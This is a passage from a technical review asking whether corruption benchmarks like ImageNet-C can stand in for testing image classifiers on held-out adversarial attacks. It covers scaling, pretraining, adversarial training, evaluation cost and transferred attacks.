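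That second figure is only an illustration. The stronger searches covered only the L-infinity attack, and a search that stalls on pixel changes may still work well on the snowflakes in the snow attack. Other networks' scores could also fall. ConvNeXt-V2-large already has 0.0% accuracy under L-infinity PGD, so it shows no sign of the same problem there, but its UA2 could still be inaccurate.

DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-V2-large are almost equally robust to average-case changes. In the results of Dünkel and colleagues, their errors are 29.8% and 29.7% of AlexNet's, respectively. DINOv2's lead of more than eight points in UA2 could be a real difference in robustness to attacks or could come from PGD failing on DINOv2.

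### Data and size on unoptimized distortions

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of data and model size, but despite its title it covers only distortions that were not optimized to fool a network. It tested 36 networks, each trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against random changes in colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric mask, objects pasted onto new backgrounds, ImageNet-C, and a collection of paintings, sketches and other artistic renditions.

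The study calls these distortions black-box attacks, meaning that the attacker can't see inside the network. But the attacker also doesn't adjust the distortions to the network's answers. For instance, every network is tested with the same masks at the same opacities. The closest thing to an attack is a separate analysis that takes each network's worst result over 11 fixed masks. The study is therefore evidence about robustness to corruptions and similar changes, not to unforeseen attacks as defined here.

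Their measure is the attack success rate $S$, the percentage of images that a network labels correctly when clean but incorrectly when distorted. If $D$ is the number of training images and $N$ the number of parameters, the lines that fit each factor on its own are

$$S=55.53-3.16\log_{10}D,\qquad S=141.18-13.39\log_{10}N$$

Ten times as much data goes with a success rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and ten times as many parameters with one 13.4 points lower. But the networks with more data also tend to be larger, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two. Fitting both factors together gives

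$$S=137.67-0.46\log_{10}D-12.53\log_{10}N$$

Increasing the data from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the success rate by 13.5 points according to the first formula but by only 2.0 points according to the joint one.

But the joint formula probably underestimates the effect of more data. Zimmerli and colleagues also list detailed results for several networks of equal size, which allow a more direct check. BEiTv2 is a transformer with self-supervised pretraining, and CLIP networks learn to match pictures with their captions. MetaCLIP, DFN and EVA02 are versions of CLIP trained on different data. The ImageNet-C column averages the rates at the five severity levels.

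| Network | Training images | Success rate on ImageNet-C, % | Average over all six groups, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiTv2-base | 1.2 million | 19.6 | 25.4 |
| BEiTv2-base | 14 million | 16.8 | 20.1 |
| CLIP ViT-large, MetaCLIP | 400 million | 28.9 | 27.1 |
| CLIP ViT-large, MetaCLIP | 2.5 billion | 24.9 | 24.3 |
| CLIP ViT-large, DFN | 2 billion | 22.0 | 24.0 |
| CLIP ViT-large, EVA02 | 2 billion | 15.4 | 18.5 |

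The overall success rate falls by about 5 points per tenfold increase in data in the BEiTv2 pair and by about 3.5 in the MetaCLIP pair, both far more than 0.46.

The difference probably arises because the joint formula counts images without regard to their quality or how the network learns from them. DINOv2's largest version, trained on 142 million images, has the lowest success rate of all 36 networks, 10.3%. SigLIP and SigLIP 2, two newer families that learn from pictures and text, have about 155 times as many training images, but their best versions only come close to that rate. EVA02 does much better than MetaCLIP with slightly less data, but its developers also changed the transformer's design, so its data can't explain the whole improvement.

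Better results on ImageNet-C don't guarantee better results even on other fixed distortions. DFN has a lower attack success rate on ImageNet-C than the smaller MetaCLIP (lower is better), but a higher one with the densest circular mask, at 87.7% compared with 83.0%. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter used to select DFN's training images may have removed too many that showed partly hidden objects.

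### Whether size helps beyond clean accuracy

Dünkel and colleagues compared five sizes of DeiT3, a family of supervised transformers. Larger models are more accurate on images with changed weather or style, but after controlling for clean accuracy, the partial correlation between size and accuracy on these images is −0.358. They conclude that better clean accuracy explains the improvement and that extra parameters provide no further benefit.

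This conclusion may depend on which measure of clean accuracy is used. All five networks score 91% or 92% on the benchmark's own unchanged pictures, with no trend by size. At the strongest level of change, accuracy rises steadily from 77% for the smallest network to 81% for the largest. So clean accuracy on these pictures can't account for the improvement, though accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs might. With only five sizes, the partial correlation is also weak evidence about larger models in general.

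Larger models don't always do better. In the same benchmark, the smallest ResNet (ResNet-18) has 49.3% of AlexNet's error and the largest (ResNet-152) has 49.8%. Scaling up DINOv2 from the small version to the large one reduces its error from 35.1% to 29.8%, but the error rises to 32.1% for the giant version.

### Self-supervised pretraining at equal size

Dünkel and colleagues compared pretraining methods by testing several versions of the same ViT-base architecture. DINO, MAE and MoCo v3 are self-supervised methods. MAE fills in hidden parts of a picture, while the other two learn to represent different views of the same picture in similar ways.

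| Training of ViT-base | Error on weather and style changes, % of AlexNet's |
|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet | 56.9 |
| Supervised, full ImageNet collection first | 46.0 |
| DINO, ImageNet | 41.2 |
| MAE, ImageNet | 38.6 |
| MoCo v3, ImageNet | 37.9 |
| Supervised with the DeiT3 recipe, ImageNet | 39.6 |

All three self-supervised methods do better than supervised pretraining that uses about ten times as many images. But so does DeiT3, which is supervised and uses a modern training recipe with stronger augmentation. Much of the apparent benefit of self-supervision may therefore come from comparing it with an old supervised recipe.

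The evidence on robustness to attacks is more mixed. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares seven self-supervised ResNet-50s with a supervised one. All eight are the same size and were pretrained on the same 1.28 million images. The paper tests them with some attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image and others that use one perturbation for the whole dataset.

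Averaged over these attacks, MoCo v3 has the highest accuracy, at 40.5%, compared with 34.5% for the supervised network. Four of the self-supervised networks do better than the supervised one, while DINO (34.2%), SwAV (32.6%) and SimCLR (32.1%) do slightly worse. Çağatan and colleagues describe self-supervised networks as consistently more robust. Their figures fit that description better when robustness is measured by the share of clean accuracy lost, but even then SwAV loses 57%, compared with 55% for the supervised network.

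MoCo v3 is the best self-supervised method in both studies, which is consistent with one kind of pretraining improving both kinds of robustness. But the attacks here must be mild, because a standard ResNet-50 with the same clean accuracy, 76.1%, has 0.0% accuracy under the L-infinity attack of Kaufmann and colleagues. The differences between pretraining methods might disappear under attacks that strong. The attacks here also don't include snow, wood grain or any other distortion from ImageNet-UA.

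The network's design can also change the ranking. Çağatan and colleagues found that MoCo v3 is less robust with a transformer than with a ResNet, while DINO is more robust with a transformer. Longer pretraining didn't reduce robustness and sometimes improved it slightly.

### Larger networks and more data in adversarial training

Scale can also be combined with adversarial training. The table lists mCEs from Liu and colleagues' study beside UA2 scores from Kaufmann and colleagues. The adversarially trained networks were all trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, but the two studies tested separately trained copies of at least some of them.

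| Architecture | mCE, ordinary | mCE, adversarially trained | UA2, ordinary | UA2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 84.7 | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 46.8 | 61.2 | 9.7 | 22.3 |
| ViT-base | 65.7 | 63.4 | – | 25.8 |

Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-base improves both scores, with or without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-base has about three and a half times as many parameters, but it also has a newer design and training recipe, so size is only one possible reason for the improvement. A developer with enough compute for the larger network could use it to offset the corruption robustness lost through adversarial training.

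More training data seems to help adversarial training a lot on CIFAR-10. Kaufmann and colleagues tested networks trained on 50 million images from an image generator, a thousand times as many as in the original dataset. One such network, trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, has a UA2 of 51.5 and a clean accuracy of 92.4%. A network with the same architecture and budget but no generated images has a UA2 of 37.3 and a clean accuracy of 89.3%. The training procedures may also differ in other ways, so the extra data may not explain the whole gain.

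More data and larger networks probably can't make adversarial training perfect, even against familiar attacks. Zimmerli and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, in which robustness on CIFAR-10 grew with model and dataset size but levelled off near 90%, partly because some attacked images no longer show a recognizable object, so people misclassify them too.

Of the CIFAR-10 networks, the one trained on the generated pictures with an L2 budget of 0.5 is the most promising for both kinds of robustness. Its UA2 is 51.2, compared with 7.4 for an ordinary network, and its clean accuracy is 95.2%, compared with 95.8%. Kaufmann and colleagues don't report its accuracy on corruptions, but earlier evidence suggests it would be good. Kireev and colleagues found that the same budget raised a smaller network's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by about five points, even without the extra data.

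## Can a corruption benchmark replace testing on held-out attacks?

A corruption benchmark can't generally replace testing on held-out (unforeseen) attacks, but it works better for some purposes than for others. Ranking models requires corruption scores to put them in roughly the same order as attack scores. Choosing one model requires only that the model with the best corruption score also be at or near the top under attack. Certifying a minimum level of robustness requires a corruption score above which no model is weak under attack, so a single exception rules out that score. Tracking progress over the years requires the two scores to rise together, even while developers are working to improve the corruption score.

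Robustness to artificial corruptions predicts robustness to natural ones fairly well. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares the accuracy of segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, on artificial and real-world corruptions. The correlation is between 0.78 and 0.86 for accuracy averaged over classes and between 0.69 and 0.77 for accuracy over all pixels. The results for attacks are much less consistent.

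### Ranking models and choosing one

One way to test whether mCE predicts UA2 is to count the pairs of models in which the one with the better mCE also has the better UA2. Guessing would get half of the pairs right. Among the six versions of ResNet-50 that Kaufmann and colleagues compare, mCE orders only 3 of the 15 pairs correctly. Among the four without adversarial training, it orders 3 of 6 correctly. With the two ordinary ConvNeXts added, it correctly orders 12 of the 15 pairs of models without adversarial training, but only 13 of all 28 pairs.

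A much larger collection of models also shows a weak connection, though with Lp attacks. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested 118 ImageNet models with AutoAttack at very small L-infinity budgets. They compared the results with the models' average scores on a set of engineering benchmarks, which include distorted images and unusual kinds of pictures. The average score explains at most 27% of the variation in accuracy under attack, a correlation of about 0.5, and the relationship isn't statistically significant at the largest budget, 1/255. Correlations for individual benchmarks range from strongly positive to strongly negative.

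Choosing one model is easier than ranking them all, because mistakes lower in the ranking don't affect the choice. The next table shows the results of picking the model with the best corruption score. The last two rows come from Li and colleagues, so they use accuracy on shifted images instead of mCE, and average accuracy under six attacks instead of UA2.

| Candidates | Model with the best corruption score | Its accuracy under attack, % | Average candidate, % | Best candidate, % |
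|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six versions of ResNet-50 | DeepAugment | 3.0 | 6.1 | 13.9 |
| The four without adversarial training | DeepAugment | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Those four and two ordinary ConvNeXts | ConvNeXt-large | 10.6 | 5.5 | 10.6 |
| Three architectures, all with L-infinity training at 4/255 | ConvNeXt-base | 22.3 | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| 20 CIFAR-10 models with L-infinity training | A combination of two networks | 46.7 | 33.7 | 46.7 |
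| 16 CIFAR-10 defences of different kinds | CARD-Deck | 0.0 | 23.4 | 47.8 |

Among all six versions of ResNet-50, choosing by mCE gives a UA2 10.9 points below that of the best version, which is worse than choosing at random. Among the four without adversarial training, the gap is only 1.8 points, but choosing by mCE still does no better than choosing at random.

Choosing a model by corruption score works well in the rows where the candidates differ mainly in architecture or in how well someone applied the same method. But choosing by clean accuracy would give the same result in both rows where the corruption score leads to the best model. Clean accuracy would work better among the three architectures with L-infinity training, where ViT-base has both the highest clean accuracy in Kaufmann and colleagues' results and the highest UA2. So there is little sign that the corruption test adds anything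 to an ordinary accuracy test for choosing a model.

### Certifying a minimum

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe robustness as a game that the defender wins only if the error rate under attack stays below a threshold set by what the task can tolerate. (The error rate on clean images has its own threshold.) A corruption score could serve as a certificate only if it guaranteed that the defender would win.

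A corruption benchmark cannot replace testing on held-out attacks for the models that Li and colleagues list. CARD-Deck ranked first for common corruptions on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, but its accuracy is 1.0% under an L-infinity attack of 8/255 and 0.0% under the six other attacks. It is also the most accurate model in the two lists on shifted images, so it would pass any accuracy threshold on those images that another listed model passes.

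A corruption benchmark can't measure error rates low enough to rule out an attack. Ford and colleagues calculate that, if the decision boundary is flat, the error rate in very strong Gaussian noise ($\sigma=0.6$) must be below $10^{-15}$ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away from the image in L2 distance. ImageNet-C has 250,000 images with Gaussian noise (50,000 photographs at five severities). A network could label all of them correctly and still have an error rate billions of times higher than that threshold.

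A bad corruption result is more informative than a good one, because an attacker can use corruptions too. Ford and colleagues point out that errors on corrupted images already show that a model isn't secure. For example, an ordinary Inception v3 network correctly labels only 3.4% of the ImageNet-C images with the strongest contrast reduction, so an attacker who can lower the contrast that far can defeat it without optimizing anything. A corruption test can therefore show that a model falls below a required minimum of robustness, but passing the test doesn't establish that the model meets that minimum.

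UA2 doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy either, because it averages over attacks. Dai and colleagues cite a benchmark of many attacks on which the best defence had only 3.3% accuracy against the worst attack. They also argue that nobody can anticipate every future attack, so developers should be able to update a deployed model quickly when a new attack appears.

### Tracking progress over years

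Corruption robustness and unforeseen-attack robustness have improved together over long periods. Kaufmann and colleagues report that UA2 rises from 1.6 for ResNet-50 to 17.7 for ConvNeXt-V2-huge, which came almost a decade later, and they conclude that general progress in computer vision has at least partly tracked unforeseen robustness. The earlier ConvNeXt-large, for which mCE is also available, scores 32 points lower than ResNet-50 on mCE and 9 points higher on UA2.

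The size of an improvement in mCE is a poor predictor of how much UA2 improves, though. ConvNeXt-large gains 0.28 points of UA2 for each point of improvement in mCE, while DeepAugment gains only 0.09. L2 training raises ResNet-50's UA2 by 12.3 points, the largest gain among the six versions of that model, but makes its mCE 12.3 points worse. A chart of the best mCE each year would not have shown this gain.

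Pretraining can also affect the two kinds of robustness differently. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that ViTs do better on ImageNet-C when they are pretrained on larger datasets. But Liu and colleagues found that pretraining on the full ImageNet collection made ViT more robust to Lp attacks and Swin less robust. They also found that MAE pretraining reduces robustness to these attacks while MoCo v3 pretraining increases it. Dünkel and colleagues, however, found the two methods almost equal on images with changed weather and style.

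A benchmark also becomes less useful for tracking progress when developers train for it, because networks can overfit to particular types of corruption, as Muthukumar and colleagues warn.

### Corruption tests as a check on suspicious defences

The best argument for corruption tests is that a defence can't pass them by hiding its gradient. Computing a network's exact robustness to attacks is NP-hard for each image, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers have to search for attacks instead, and a defence can look robust just because the search fails. A corruption test involves no search and uses only the labels that the network returns.

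Ford and colleagues use accuracy in Gaussian noise as a sanity check for defences. They tested failed defences that compress the image, reduce its number of colour levels, move some of its pixels, remove noise from it, or randomly resize and pad it. None of these improved accuracy in the noise, whereas adversarial training does on CIFAR-10. Ford and colleagues therefore recommend being highly skeptical of any defence that improves robustness to Lp attacks but shows no gains on other distortions.

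However, the check can raise false alarms. The adversarially trained MNIST network and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested are more robust to small attacks than ordinary networks, but less accurate on noisy images. Someone who applied the check strictly would reject adversarial training, the defence that has held up best.

A corruption benchmark can also miss weaknesses to attacks. DINOv2 handles changes in weather and style well, so a corruption test would have given no reason to doubt its PGD result, which stronger searches overturned. VOne networks, which imitate an early stage of the brain's visual system, may be another example. Their developers reported gains on both attacks and common corruptions, but Hoak and colleagues had to drop all seven VOne networks from their study because AutoAttack couldn't run on networks with altered or masked gradients.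 They suggest that the earlier attack results may have overestimated the networks' robustness. Poor performance in noise is a reason to examine a defence more closely, but good performance isn't enough to show that it resists attacks.

### What the attacks cost

For ImageNet-C, a network labels 75 images per photograph. For UA2, the eight core attacks take 80 to 100 gradient steps each, or 740 in total at one distortion level. A gradient step takes about three times as much computation as labelling an image, because it also requires a backward pass through the network. The attacks therefore take about as much computation as labelling 2,200 images, roughly 30 times as much as ImageNet-C. Testing all three distortion levels would take about 90 times as much as ImageNet-C.

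A graphics processor that labels 2,000 images a second would take about half an hour to run ImageNet-C on all 50,000 photographs, and about 15 hours to run UA2. Drawing the snow or wood grain should add little time, because Kaufmann and colleagues found that most of their attacks are not much slower than an Lp attack with the same number of steps. Fifteen hours is manageable for one finished model, but comparing a hundred training runs would take 1,500 hours, or about two months on one processor.

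The easiest way to save time is to attack fewer photographs. With 1,000 photographs, UA2 would take about 18 minutes, less than the full ImageNet-C. For the L2-trained ResNet-50, the standard error would then be between 0.4 and 1 percentage point, depending on how often the network classifies the same photographs correctly under several attacks. That is precise enough to distinguish its UA2 of 13.9 from the ordinary network's 1.6, but not AugMix's 3.5 from DeepAugment's 3.0. Corruption tests also take less time with fewer photographs, but 18 minutes is short enough that time is no longer a good reason to skip the attacks.

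Cutting the number of steps is riskier, because a weaker search may overestimate some models' robustness more than others'. In the earlier version of the benchmark, going from 200 steps to 50 hardly changed the results, but nobody has shown that searches much shorter than that are safe. A better search can save more time. Li and colleagues needed 80 attack runs for each model, which made AutoAttack impractical, so they used MM5, which is about 32 times faster and gives similar results. However, MM5 is an Lp attack, and they did not test a version for distortions such as snow.

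### Unoptimized and transferred attacks

The least demanding substitute is to run the eight attacks with random settings, which requires only eight labelled images per photograph. But this is another corruption benchmark, and DeepAugment also ranks first on it among the six versions of ResNet-50.

Transferred attacks look more promising. A researcher optimizes the distortions once against one network, the source, and then tests other networks on the resulting images. Each new model therefore has to label only eight images per photograph, and the researcher doesn't need its gradient.

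Kaufmann and colleagues tried this with four networks and 1,000 photographs, using each network in turn as the source. The transferred column below shows each network's average accuracy on images optimized against the other three. ResNet-50's accuracy under direct attack is 13.2% here but 1.6% in the main results. That difference is far too large to be sampling error, so these figures are comparable only with each other.

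| Network | Clean, % | Random settings, % | Transferred attacks, % | Direct attacks, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 82.1 | 74.7 | 66.7 | 12.2 |
| ViT-small | 78.5 | 69.2 | 56.9 | 6.5 |
| Swin-small, L-infinity training at 4/255 | 71.1 | 58.2 | 50.2 | 21.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.2 | 56.4 | 40.7 | 13.2 |

Transferred attacks rank the four networks in the same order as random settings do, for each source separately. Direct attacks rank them very differently, with ViT-small dropping from second to last and the adversarially trained Swin rising from third to first. Four networks are too few to establish a rule, since two unrelated rankings of four would be identical one time in 24. Kaufmann and colleagues don't give ImageNet-C results for these networks, but random settings agreed closely with mCE among the six versions of ResNet-50, so transferred attacks probably rank models much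 as corruptions do.

Images optimized against one model also lower another model's accuracy much less than a direct attack does. Those optimized against ResNet-50 leave ViT-small with 60.0% accuracy and ConvNeXt-V2-tiny with 67.7%. For ViT-small, that is 9 points below its accuracy with random settings, whereas a direct attack lowers it by 63 points. The adversarially trained Swin is the most effective of the four source models. Its images reduce ResNet-50's accuracy to 37.0%, compared with 42% or 43% for images from the other two sources.

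Transferred attacks are still useful for finding hidden gradients. A direct attack should do at least as much damage as an attack with the same budget that was optimized against a different network. If the transferred images do more damage, the direct search has failed, and the defence's score is too high. This comparison avoids the false alarms of the noise test because it doesn't depend on a good defence also helping with noise.

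### Which test to run

| Purpose | Test |
|---|---|
| Predicting accuracy in bad weather or with poor cameras | ImageNet-C, along with corruptions that it doesn't contain |
| Narrowing down many versions of one training method | Clean accuracy and ImageNet-C, then direct attacks on the best few |
| Choosing between different training methods | Direct attacks on at least 1,000 photographs, or more if the scores are close |
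| Claiming a minimum level of robustness | Direct attacks with the strongest available searches, with a separate threshold for each attack |
| Tracking progress over years | Both benchmarks, with new held-out attacks once developers start training on the old ones |
| Checking a suspicious defence | Noise, transferred attacks and a stronger search such as AutoAttack |

Some real attackers have only image-editing software, and neither benchmark represents their attacks well. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) tests classifiers on combinations of edits such as colour changes, blending and style transfer, which resemble what people have used to get pictures past Google's image policy classifiers. The edits fool most current classifiers, and the benchmark keeps some of them out of training to test whether a defence generalizes. Lp adversarial training doesn't help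 against such edits, so a developer whose classifier screens uploaded pictures would need this test even after running Lp attacks.
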